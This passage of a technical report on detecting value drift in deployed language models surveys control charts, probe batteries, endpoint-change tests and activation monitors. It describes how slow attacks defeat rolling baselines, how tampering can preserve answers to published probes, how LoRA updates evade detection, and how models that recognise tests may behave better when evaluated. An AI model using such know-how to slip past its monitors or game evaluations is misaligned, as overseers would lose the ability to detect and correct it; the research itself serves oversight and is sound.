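| Average of all 11 topics | −6 | −43 | +49 |

A monitor that charted only the average share of supportive replies would show a six-point fall and miss the 40-point fall on climate. The change is obvious in the average share of opposing replies, so a monitor should keep all three categories.

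Some of the difference in sign may come from the labels. GPT-4o judged support for "family and relationship values", but the training pairs set inclusive values against traditional ones, so a reply in favour of traditional families could count as support. The corresponding run on Qwen is a clearer example, because neutral replies became 28 points more common on climate action and 58 points less common on abortion, while the average over all topics fell by only 13 points.

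These shifts are much larger than a covert change would be, but the same cancellation can occur at any size. If an update makes a model three points more lenient on half the topics and three points stricter on the rest, the overall average does not move. The monitor therefore needs at least one chart per topic.

Grouping values that tend to appear together carries a similar risk. Anthropic found more than 3,000 values in Claude's real conversations and condensed them into a few axes this way. "Warm" replies, for instance, are often "encouraging" too. This makes models easier to compare, but an update that made replies warmer and less encouraging could leave the model's score on the axis they share roughly unchanged.

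### Public probes, confidential probes and rotation

Publishing a battery of questions lets outsiders repeat the measurements and check the operator's claims. It also lets a tamperer preserve the model's old answers to those questions while changing its answers to others. This could happen by accident if the published questions and their usual answers end up in the training data for an update.

All probes pass through the provider's servers, so if the provider is under suspicion, a probe is secret only until its first use, and a battery sent in the same words every day is easy to spot. Even a secret probe can still look like a test. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognized two private OpenAI evaluations as tests about as reliably as public ones, apparently from obvious cues such as exam-style wording.

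A model with fixed weights does not learn from answering a probe, so repetition alone does not make the probe less informative. But if developers test each candidate update against the battery and adjust the update until it passes, they will gradually fit the model to the battery, and a pass will be weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The team that trains the model should therefore not see all the probes.

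Rotation, which means regularly replacing some of the probes, limits both kinds of exposure. It does not disturb the chart if each new dilemma has its own baseline from the approved model before it enters the battery. But calibration can take more calls than the monitoring itself. Replacing 20 dilemmas a month, with 500 calibration answers for each, takes 10,000 calls, while sending 200 probes a day takes about 6,000 a month.

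An operator who can still run the approved model can send each probe once to both that model and the new one. Because no probe is reused, there is nothing to memorize. But as with the paired test by Richter and colleagues, this takes more calls, about four times as many as a comparison with a known baseline.

A reasonable compromise is to publish part of the battery and rotate the rest. The operator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the confidential part in advance. If an alarm leads to a dispute, the operator can then reveal the questions to prove that nobody chose them after seeing the answers.

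### Who decides which verdicts are correct

A drift monitor compares the model only with its approved version, so it doesn't require a right answer to any dilemma. It can therefore show that the model's judgments are unchanged, but not whether they are good.

Li, Kang and De Bie, for example, gave 13 models 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person telling the story behaved badly. The forum condemned 53.6% of the storytellers and the models condemned 39.6% on average, with 12 of the 13 below the forum's rate. If an operator approved a model at 39.6% and used it as the baseline, the monitor would report no drift while the rate stayed there. It would raise an alarm if an update moved the rate to 53.6%, even though the model's rate would then match the forum's.

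Matching the forum may not be the right goal either. Li and colleagues point out that their human baselines reflect specific populations. A hospital, a religious school and a national regulator could reasonably approve different verdicts on assisted dying.

The people who approve a model make the moral decision about its behaviour, and the monitor only checks that the approved behaviour continues. Setting up the monitor also requires value judgments about which topics to test, how large a shift should raise an alarm, and whether shifts towards leniency and strictness count equally. The approval record should state who made these judgments and why.

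### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline comes from one calibration period. A rolling baseline comes from recent answers, such as those of the last 30 days, which reduces alarms when ordinary conditions change.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two in a simulated group of five AI agents. Each agent had a memory and learned by asking the others questions. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed over time, such as those about the weather. The monitor summarized the group's replies as one number per step and set limits at two and three standard deviations on either side of the average from a reference period.

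With fixed limits based on steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned new answers. Limits based on the latest 200 steps moved with the group and avoided most of these alarms.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent harmful. From step 400 it replaced a growing share of its answers with a set phrase, eventually reaching 75%. The rolling chart clearly signalled the attack when this rise took 10 steps or fewer. When it took 800 steps, the limits drifted with the group's behaviour, and the chart mostly stayed within them. The other agents' accuracy then declined slowly and settled at a lower level than after the sudden attack.

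When a shift lasts, a rolling baseline gradually fills with observations made after it. Once the baseline contains nothing else, the chart can no longer detect the shift. For example, if a model's "wrong" rate drops from 80% to 77% and the baseline covers the last 30 days, the baseline will be 79% after ten days and 77% after thirty. A monitor that has not raised an alarm by then will miss the drop.

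A slow change is even harder to detect with a rolling baseline. Suppose the rate falls by 0.02 percentage points a day. Over a year it drops from 80% to 72.7%, but it is never more than about 0.3 points below the 30-day average. A CUSUM tuned to a three-point fall tends to rise only when the gap exceeds about 1.5 points, so any alarm would be mostly due to chance. With a fixed baseline and 200 probes a day, the same CUSUM would usually raise an alarm within about three months, before the rate had fallen by two points.

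Helm and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their rolling chart. Under certain assumptions about how harmful replies spread, and with enough harmful agents, an attacker can move the group by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the chance of an alarm as close as desired to the ordinary false-alarm rate. The proof also assumes that observations are independent in normal operation, which they acknowledge was not true even in their simulation. They add that CUSUM is also vulnerable if its baseline rolls, though evading both charts at once might be harder.

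Some researchers conjecture that, under suitable conditions, no monitor can both tolerate legitimate change and detect harmful drift from every possible adversary.

### Does the trade-off apply to a model with frozen weights?

The trade-off arises when legitimate and harmful changes look alike in the data. The agents in the simulation had to learn because some correct answers changed. When Helm and colleagues stopped the agents from updating what they already knew, the group settled into a constant state. A fixed baseline would suit that state well, but the agents' accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than guessing.

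A deployed language model whose weights should be frozen resembles that second group. If each probe starts a new conversation and describes a dilemma completely, the distribution of verdicts should not change between approved updates. A fixed baseline then has no legitimate change to accommodate, and a slow attack cannot shift it, so the conjectured trade-off does not apply.

A deployed chatbot may search the web, remember earlier conversations or receive the date in its system prompt. If a country legalizes assisted dying, a chatbot with web search may begin to answer questions about it differently, and that change may be appropriate. The operator can avoid much of this by switching off search and memory for the probes and stating all the relevant facts in the question. A product whose model learns continuously would still face the full trade-off. Server changes unrelated to values may also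 alter the answers, and a fixed baseline will then raise alarms that someone has to investigate.

Approved updates legitimately change verdicts, but each one has a date and an owner. An operator can use the change record to tell approved changes from unapproved ones, which no chart can do from the answers alone. The monitor therefore depends on an honest approval process, because someone with the power to approve updates could hide a harmful shift in one, and resetting the baseline would then make that shift the new standard.

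### Keeping the approved model as the reference

The operator should keep a copy of the approved model, its system prompt, sampling settings and serving software. Stored answers are enough to run a chart, but a stored model can also answer new questions. When the chart raises an alarm, the operator can send the test questions to both models on the same servers and have the same judge score the replies. If the deployed model condemns an act 77% of the time and the stored one still condemns it 80% of the time, the deployed model or its prompt has changed. If both now condemn it 77% of the time, the servers or the judge are the likelier cause. With 10,000 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, small enough to distinguish a 3-point gap from no gap.

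The baseline should change only when someone documents and approves an update. Before release, the operator runs the battery on both versions and records how far the answers on each topic have moved and who accepted the difference. The new version then needs its own calibration answers and near-tie dilemmas, and its CUSUM restarts at zero. An alarm alone should never reset the baseline. The unauthorized change to Grok's prompt in February 2025 would not have qualified for a reset, so an alarm about it would have stayed active until someone reversed the change.

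Resetting the baseline at each approved update still allows drift to build up. If quarterly updates each make the model 1.5 points more lenient, every update stays within a three-point limit, but after two years the "wrong" rate has fallen from 80% to 68%. The operator should therefore also keep the first approved version and set a limit on total drift from it.

Helm and colleagues warn that an adversary who is active during the reference period can shape the standard for all later behaviour. If a tamperer changes the model before calibration, the monitor will treat the altered verdicts as normal and may raise an alarm when someone repairs the model. The operator can reduce this risk by calibrating on the exact copy that reviewers examined, before it goes into service.

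Few API customers can keep a copy of a closed model, so the nearest substitute is a dated version, if the provider offers one. Once the provider retires that version, the customer's saved answers become the only reference.

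## Can an outsider tell that the served model has changed at all?

An API customer who cannot keep a copy of the approved model can still check whether the service is running the same model, in the same configuration, as it was yesterday. This is easier than checking whether the model's values have changed. It doesn't require moral dilemmas or a judge model, and it can cost less than a dollar a year.

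Some providers have attached a label to each reply that could show whether the model has changed. OpenAI's label, the system fingerprint, is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the reply. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Four of the names included a date. Every name returned at least 37 different labels, and no label accounted for more than 19% of a name's replies. Because an alarm on each new label would go off constantly, and OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, outsiders have to compare the replies themselves.

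### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced one way of doing this in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor collects two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set comes from the API. The other comes from a trusted copy of the model or, if the model is closed, from the same API at an earlier date. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If nothing has changed, replies from different sets should resemble each other as much as replies from the same set do. The test statistic, called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is

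(average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

To find out how large this number gets by chance, the auditor can pool the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two new sets and recalculate it. This is a *permutation test*. Its p-value is the share of random splits that give a number at least as large as the original.

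Gao and colleagues collected ten replies to each of 25 prompts, which asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. They altered open models by lowering the precision of the weights or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, but its power was much lower for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, although the prompts had nothing to do with code.

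They then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions, so an ordinary choice of precision would not count against it. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The test loses its power when only some replies change. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from a lower-precision copy into those from the original. When 20% of the replies came from the copy, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an unchanged model.

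The test would also be poor at detecting changes in verdicts. Suppose each reply is one word and the rate of "wrong" falls from 80% to 77%. Two replies from the first set match 68% of the time, two from the second match 64.6% of the time, and one from each match 66.2% of the time, so the discrepancy is only 0.0018. With ten replies per prompt, chance variation would hide it. The test can help detect a shift this small only if the same update also changed the model's wording more visibly.

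### Log-probability tracking

A reply shows only the token that the model happened to choose. Where a service also returns log probabilities, the auditor learns how close the other candidates came. Chauvin and colleagues built a test on this in 2025:

1. On each of two occasions, send the one-letter prompt "x" ten times and request a single token, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Services return between 5 and 20 of these.
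2. For each token that appears anywhere in the data, average its log probability on each occasion. If a reply omits the token, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|.
4. Run a permutation test on the 20 replies to see whether S is larger than chance would explain.

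If three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.9 and −2.6 on Monday and −0.6, −1.8 and −2.5 on Tuesday, S is 0.1. Whether that is a large change depends on the endpoint. Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is the same, because the server batches each request with other people's and may send it to different hardware.

The letter "x" works as a prompt because fine-tuning and lower precision usually change all the weights, which slightly changes the reply to almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved the results by only about one percentage point.

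To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 variants of each model tested. They made the variants by fine-tuning the model on 1 to 512 examples, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They used five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The score is the AUC, the chance that comparing a variant with its original gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

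| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two scores overlap, so the new test's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower price. It was also more sensitive to small changes. It could reliably detect the loss of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions required a loss of about 6% and model equality testing a loss of half.

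All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In one model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning, and after 256 steps it had still moved them 250 times less. Both kinds of training used the same learning rate, but developers usually choose a higher one for LoRA, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect than these. The difficulty with LoRA is still an important weakness, because it is a convenient way to adjust a model's behaviour slightly.

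Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Hourly tests at the 5% level would have given about 440 false alarms per endpoint per year, so the researchers used a stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 replies with the 24 before it and raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average over 100 recent values.

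The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers wrote to some providers about the earlier cases, but no provider confirmed a specific change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

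These 37 cases provide little evidence about small changes. When S is 1.0, a typical token has become 2.7 times more or less likely, so the rule lost most of the sensitivity shown in the benchmark. Its false-alarm interval is also unknown. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM instead.

### When a service returns only text

In February 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a method for services that hide log probabilities. It relies on near-ties between two candidates for the first output token. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the weights can break such a tie.

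The auditor finds these prompts by trial and error, sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those whose replies don't all start with the same token. The auditor then collects 50 reference replies to each of the five chosen prompts. To check the model later, the auditor sends each prompt three more times and measures how far the new mix of tokens is from the old one.

Several prompts are necessary because three replies to one prompt provide little evidence. When two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. It does so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

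On TinyChange variants of nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues found usable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first token.

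They also ran daily checks on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with Together AI's announcement in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model. This is stronger confirmation than there was for any of the 37 earlier alarms, but replacing a model is a far larger change than slightly shifting its verdicts.

The Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, comes closer to the sequential detectors used in statistics. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, compares the replies with a baseline sample, and adds the result to a running total of evidence based on e-values. In controlled trials it detected a new model, new serving software or lower precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop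 in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper reports no measured false-alarm interval. Every comparison also uses the same baseline sample, so an unusual baseline would affect them all.

### What an alarm can and cannot mean

None of these tests can show whether a model's values have changed. In December 2025 the Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, almost every check of one model raised an alarm. One of the 37 alarms from log-probability tracking probably came from a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

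Changes in judgment can be just as hard to explain. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in a startup, varying the founder's name and university. The prompts and the dated model name were the same in September 2025 and September 2026. The overall pattern of nine biases differed between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single bias had clearly changed once Facchini corrected for multiple tests and treated each founder's name as one observation. A repeat five weeks after the second round showed no detectable difference from it. An outsider cannot tell from the replies whether OpenAI had altered the serving system or replaced the model.

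A test can also miss a change if its requests don't go through the product where the change was made. The edited prompts in the Grok incidents belonged to the chatbot on X, so a monitor that sent "x" to xAI's API would probably have detected nothing. A test can cover a product's system prompt only by sending requests through the product, where log probabilities are rarely available. Even then, an instruction that applies only to questions about assisted dying may hardly affect the reply to a single letter. TinyChange doesn't measure how well tests detect prompt changes, because all its variants alter only the weights.

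Outsiders can also lose the access these checks need. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there impossible.

### Using a cheap alarm to start a value battery

Chauvin and colleagues propose their test as a first stage whose alerts would trigger a more thorough investigation. They did not try this, but a rough calculation shows how much it could save.

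A battery that sends 200 probes a day for each of 20 values uses 1.46 million probes a year. The operator could instead run the battery only after a change alarm and compare the results once with the stored baseline. If the baseline is well measured, about 4,100 probes per value would detect a fall from 80% to 77% nine times out of ten, with a 1% chance of a false positive across all 20 values and both directions. That is about 83,000 probes per alarm. At one alarm a year, close to the rate in the study of 189 endpoints, the operator would use 94% fewer probes. The operator could also finish within a few days, while continuous monitoring takes about two weeks to detect the same fall. But if harmless changes set off the alarm every month, the total would rise to about a million probes a year.

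After a harmless change, the operator can give the change detector a new baseline, as the Stability Monitor does automatically, but the value battery must keep its old baseline.

The main risk is a change that the first stage misses, because the battery then never runs. If the first stage catches 60% of harmful changes and the battery detects 90% of those, the two together detect 54%. The misses would be systematic and would include LoRA updates, instructions limited to one topic, and faults that affect a small share of requests, all of which could change moral verdicts.

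The operator can limit this risk by continuously running a small version of the battery. With 20 probes a day for each of the 20 values, and an overall false alarm rate of one every 500 days, CUSUM would detect the fall to 77% in about three months. This background check and one triggered comparison a year would together use about a sixth as many probes as the full battery.

### Hashes and attestation

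Someone with access to the weights can check them for changes without statistics. A *hash* is a short string calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the string. A developer can compare the hash of the weights in service with the hash of the approved weights. An outsider who receives only the hash has to trust whoever sent it.

*Attestation* reduces the need for that trust. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, measures what the operator loads into it and signs the result with a key tied to the hardware. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this to language models by hashing the weights once at startup and signing the hash. The slowdown can be small. Cai and colleagues measured a 3% loss of throughput when a Llama model with 8 billion parameters handled 64 requests at once.

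A hash of the weights does not cover the system prompt, so the signed measurement has to include that too. The hash also identifies a model without describing its behaviour. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes running an audit inside the trusted environment and signing the results together with a hash of what was audited. Without seeing the weights, a regulator could then confirm that those now in service are the ones that gave certain verdicts on a test battery. Imamura's prototype checked the security of Python code, not a language model. A developer could also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so the regulator would have to choose the battery.

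All this requires the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found that model equality testing was the only defence customers could run alone against a dishonest provider.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then proves that a reply is consistent with them. One proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor. The system would expose an edited prompt, because the commitment covers the prompt. But it is designed to catch providers who run a cheaper model, so its default settings accept a reply even if just under half of its tokens break the sampling rule. A provider who changed only the word "wrong"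 to "acceptable" in a long reply would pass the check.

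## How small a shift in a model's dispositions has been detected?

Knowing that a deployed model has changed isn't enough to establish that its values have changed. The most careful measurements so far concern *dispositions*, a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests. Researchers usually test a disposition by asking a model what it would do, whereas a moral probe involves asking it to judge an act. In both cases the answers are noisy and can shift by a few points without anyone noticing. Researchers have mostly caused the shift themselves, by fine-tuning a model or changing its task, and then compared fixed sets of answers or dialogues. These experiments show how small a shift a method can detect, but not how long a monitor of a deployed model's moral verdicts would take to raise an alarm.

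### Drift in known doses

Kaplan induced drift of controlled strength in two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. The 6,000 medical questions and the amount of training were the same in each main run. The share of subtly harmful answers varied from none to all, and the rest were correct.

The reference was a version trained only on correct answers rather than the original model, because even harmless training can change behaviour. After training on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. A deployment monitor should count this drop as drift, since users of the updated model would experience it, but in this comparison, using the original model as the reference would have obscured the effect of training on harmful answers.

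Thirty questions, each in six paraphrases, tested self-interest, meaning whether the model would decline resources, access or influence that its task did not need. Another thirty, also in six paraphrases each, tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. The last set was 35 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. A judge model sorted the replies into categories, and hedged or conditional answers did not count as aligned.

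In the null tests, two samples from the same version typically differed by about three points on self-interest, mostly because of randomness in the models' answers rather than the judge. The intervals were as reliable for oversight and harmful requests as for self-interest. They excluded zero in 1 of 40 cases for oversight and in none of 40 for harmful requests.

Kaplan used the noise in each comparison to calculate the *minimum detectable drift*, the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. It equals 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on, and the minimum was about 3 points. With reasoning off, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 85% of the time, and the minimum was 6.5 to 8 points. Llama gave the aligned answer about 63% of the time, and the minimum was 8 to 11 points.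 Smaller changes are detectable when the rate is near 100% because the answers vary less. The test was much less sensitive on the harmful requests, with minimums of 11 to 23 points.

The test would therefore usually miss a three-point fall in Llama, or in Qwen with reasoning off. Detecting it would take roughly 140 to 390 questions instead of 30. An operator who only needs to detect shifts on a fixed set of questions could instead ask those questions more often.

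Other studies report smaller shifts in behaviour that starts out very rare. Kaplan cites an experiment by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after training on insecure code, and 0.07% without it. Averaging over many models can reveal a difference that small. For a single model, distinguishing a 0.4% rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. The original test for this kind of misalignment has only eight questions, so most such measurements are too imprecise to show that a particular model has changed.

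### How reasoning can hide a shift

The table shows how far the share of aligned self-interest answers moved, in percentage points, relative to the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
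| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful, the same weights showed a drop of 1.2 points when tested with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and 30.4 points with reasoning off. On 240 new medical questions, 2% of answers were harmful with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of it, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning short. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots, or with one sentence repeated, reduced the drop from 23 points to 15. This suggests that a reasoning phase has some effect whatever it contains, although Kaplan made that comparison after seeing the data.

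The reasoning did not appear to conceal bad intentions. At 75% harmful, the reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, and fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

The rate falls less with reasoning on partly because it starts closer to 100%, where the same shift in log-odds changes it by fewer percentage points. With reasoning off, the fall from 87.8% to 57.4% is a shift of about 1.7 in log-odds. With reasoning on, the same shift would lower the rate by about 12 points from its starting value of 96.6%. The measured drop was 1.2 points, so another factor must also contribute. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the influence of the model's original safety training. Kaplan proposes testing the first explanation by fine-tuning on answers that include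 reasoning.

Whether reasoning is on or off can matter far more to a monitor than the number of probes. Suppose a CUSUM tuned to each of these drops allows one false alarm per 100,000 independent probes. It would detect the change at 75% harmful within a few dozen probes with reasoning off, but would need more than 2,000 with reasoning on, even if the 1.2-point drop were real.

OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because these account for most usage, and its capability tests at the highest, according to *GPT 5 6 August Updates*. Testing at the low setting would have exposed the drift in Qwen. But an update could also change a model's conclusions after reasoning without changing its direct answers, so each setting customers use needs its own baseline and chart. Using two charts instead of one, with the same overall false-alarm interval, adds only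 about 260 probes to each chart's delay in detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, but it doubles the total number of probes.

Discarding unfinished replies can also hide drift. In the main experiments, when Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, the software discarded the attempt and retried. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drop of about four points became detectable at 75% harmful. The drift seemed larger in the longest deliberations, though the evidence is weak. A monitor should at least count the replies it discards.

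### What an overall score would have missed

A preliminary run used 47 questions covering seven dispositions. Training on entirely harmful advice changed the overall score by −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so it showed no clear drift. But self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

Kaplan chose those two dispositions for the main study because they had moved most. Selecting the largest effects tends to exaggerate them, so the main study used new questions, and self-interest fell by 12 points rather than the 18 measured earlier. An operator who investigates whichever chart moved most should likewise expect the shift to be smaller when measured again, and should confirm its size on fresh answers.

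For the version at 75% harmful with reasoning on, the 90% interval put the true change within 2.9 points of zero. But that version ran on a different server instance from its reference, and the interval doesn't account for differences between instances, which can reach about three points. A three-point shift could therefore still have been present.

The unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on a later server instance, and the 95% interval excluded zero. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan left out replies that took no position, often because the model had misunderstood the question. A monitor that assigned every confused reply to a moral category could therefore raise a false alarm.

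### When a model recognizes the test

Two judge models rated these questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. If recognizing a test had suppressed the model's drift, its answers to the most test-like questions might have shifted least, but Kaplan found essentially no correlation between the ratings and the size of the shift across the 30 self-interest questions.

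In 11% to 15% of probes, Qwen's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, both in the original model and in the versions trained on medical advice. The rate rose to 75% when each probe followed 100 examples of harmful advice written as if Qwen had given it, but the examples did not shift its self-interest answers. Kaplan treats this as some reassurance that recognizing the test did not drive the results. This evidence is ambiguous, because a model that noticed the test and answered more carefully would also show no shift.

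Frontier models can often recognize a test when asked to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. A model with this ability may not use it or act on what it recognizes.

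Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites one study in which stated awareness of a test had little effect on open reasoning models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. It also cites an experiment in which models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer, even though they never mentioned a test.

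That last result is the most troubling for drift monitoring. If an update strengthens a model's tendency to behave better in tests, that tendency no longer cancels out when a monitor compares the two versions. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. If an update made a model more lenient in ordinary use and also better at spotting tests, its verdicts on questions that are easy to recognize as a test might not change.

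Probes taken from real conversations are harder to recognize as tests, but they carry traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. In experiments by Li and colleagues, every judge model rated agent transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by any other model. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with a different model did not remove the differences between model families, so Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test. Replacing the stored conversations that a monitor replays may therefore change how much its probes look like tests.

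### Reading the model's internal activity

A developer can also look for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits this way, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. For each trait, they ran the original model with system prompts that expressed the trait and with others that contradicted it. They used the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts as the direction for that trait.

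Every ten steps during fine-tuning, the monitor ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average activation had moved along the seven directions. A statistical model trained on earlier fine-tuning runs used these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers. The monitor flagged any checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6%.

The test covered 468 checkpoints from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with three training datasets that were not used for calibration. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. All five false positives came from runs that later became dangerous. The monitor gave advance warning in only four of the 24 dangerous runs. It flagged 16 at the same checkpoint where the answers crossed the 6% line and four afterwards. Its main advantage is that reading activations takes less compute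 than generating and judging answers at every checkpoint.

The calibration did not always work under new conditions. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the same kind of monitor initially missed every dangerous checkpoint. After Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated it on that model, it missed 16.4% of them. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints when fine-tuning changed all the weights. They also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

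Kaplan used the same code to read Qwen's activations. With 75% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, although the answers with reasoning on had barely changed. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did. The reading was also noisy. With 25% harmful data it had moved 20% of the way, while two training runs on identical data with different random seeds differed by 16%. An alarm based on this reading alone would go off after many harmless updates.

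The pattern across all seven traits is more specific. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless training also produced large movements, but the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the harmless checkpoints. It missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) needs no labelled examples of harm. The method runs 10 to 30 prompts through both the original and the fine-tuned model and subtracts one model's activations from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into separate features, then helps remove differences in style. The score is the size of the remaining difference.

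When 1% of the training examples were harmful medical advice, this score separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly (an AUC of 1.000). For models trained on a harmless legal persona, it did no better than chance. According to the abstract, the result at 1% held for four architectures, but the detailed tests at that level used one model with only 0.5 billion parameters. On SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion, the AUC was about 0.82 when 5% of the examples were harmful. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.86 when the attacker used a very small LoRA adapter, which tests of served models also detect poorly.

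Parekh also reports finding no harm in generated text until the harmful share reached 7.5%. This evaluation used only 30 prompts, and even if none of 30 replies is harmful, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. A larger behavioural test might have detected the change at a lower share.

Both methods need the model's activations and a trusted earlier version, so nearly all API customers of closed models can't use them. Kaplan's results suggest that testing the model with reasoning off, where the provider allows it, could be a partial substitute. With reasoning off, self-interest had moved 71% of its full distance at 75% harmful, the same fraction as the internal reading.

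### A CUSUM that missed most of the changes

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran drift detectors on 100-turn dialogues. In each, a model tracked something like a budget or the stock in several warehouses and answered one question per turn. A program calculated the right answers. In some dialogues the questions became harder, and sometimes easier again, on a fixed schedule, so the drift was in the model's accuracy and came from changes in the task.

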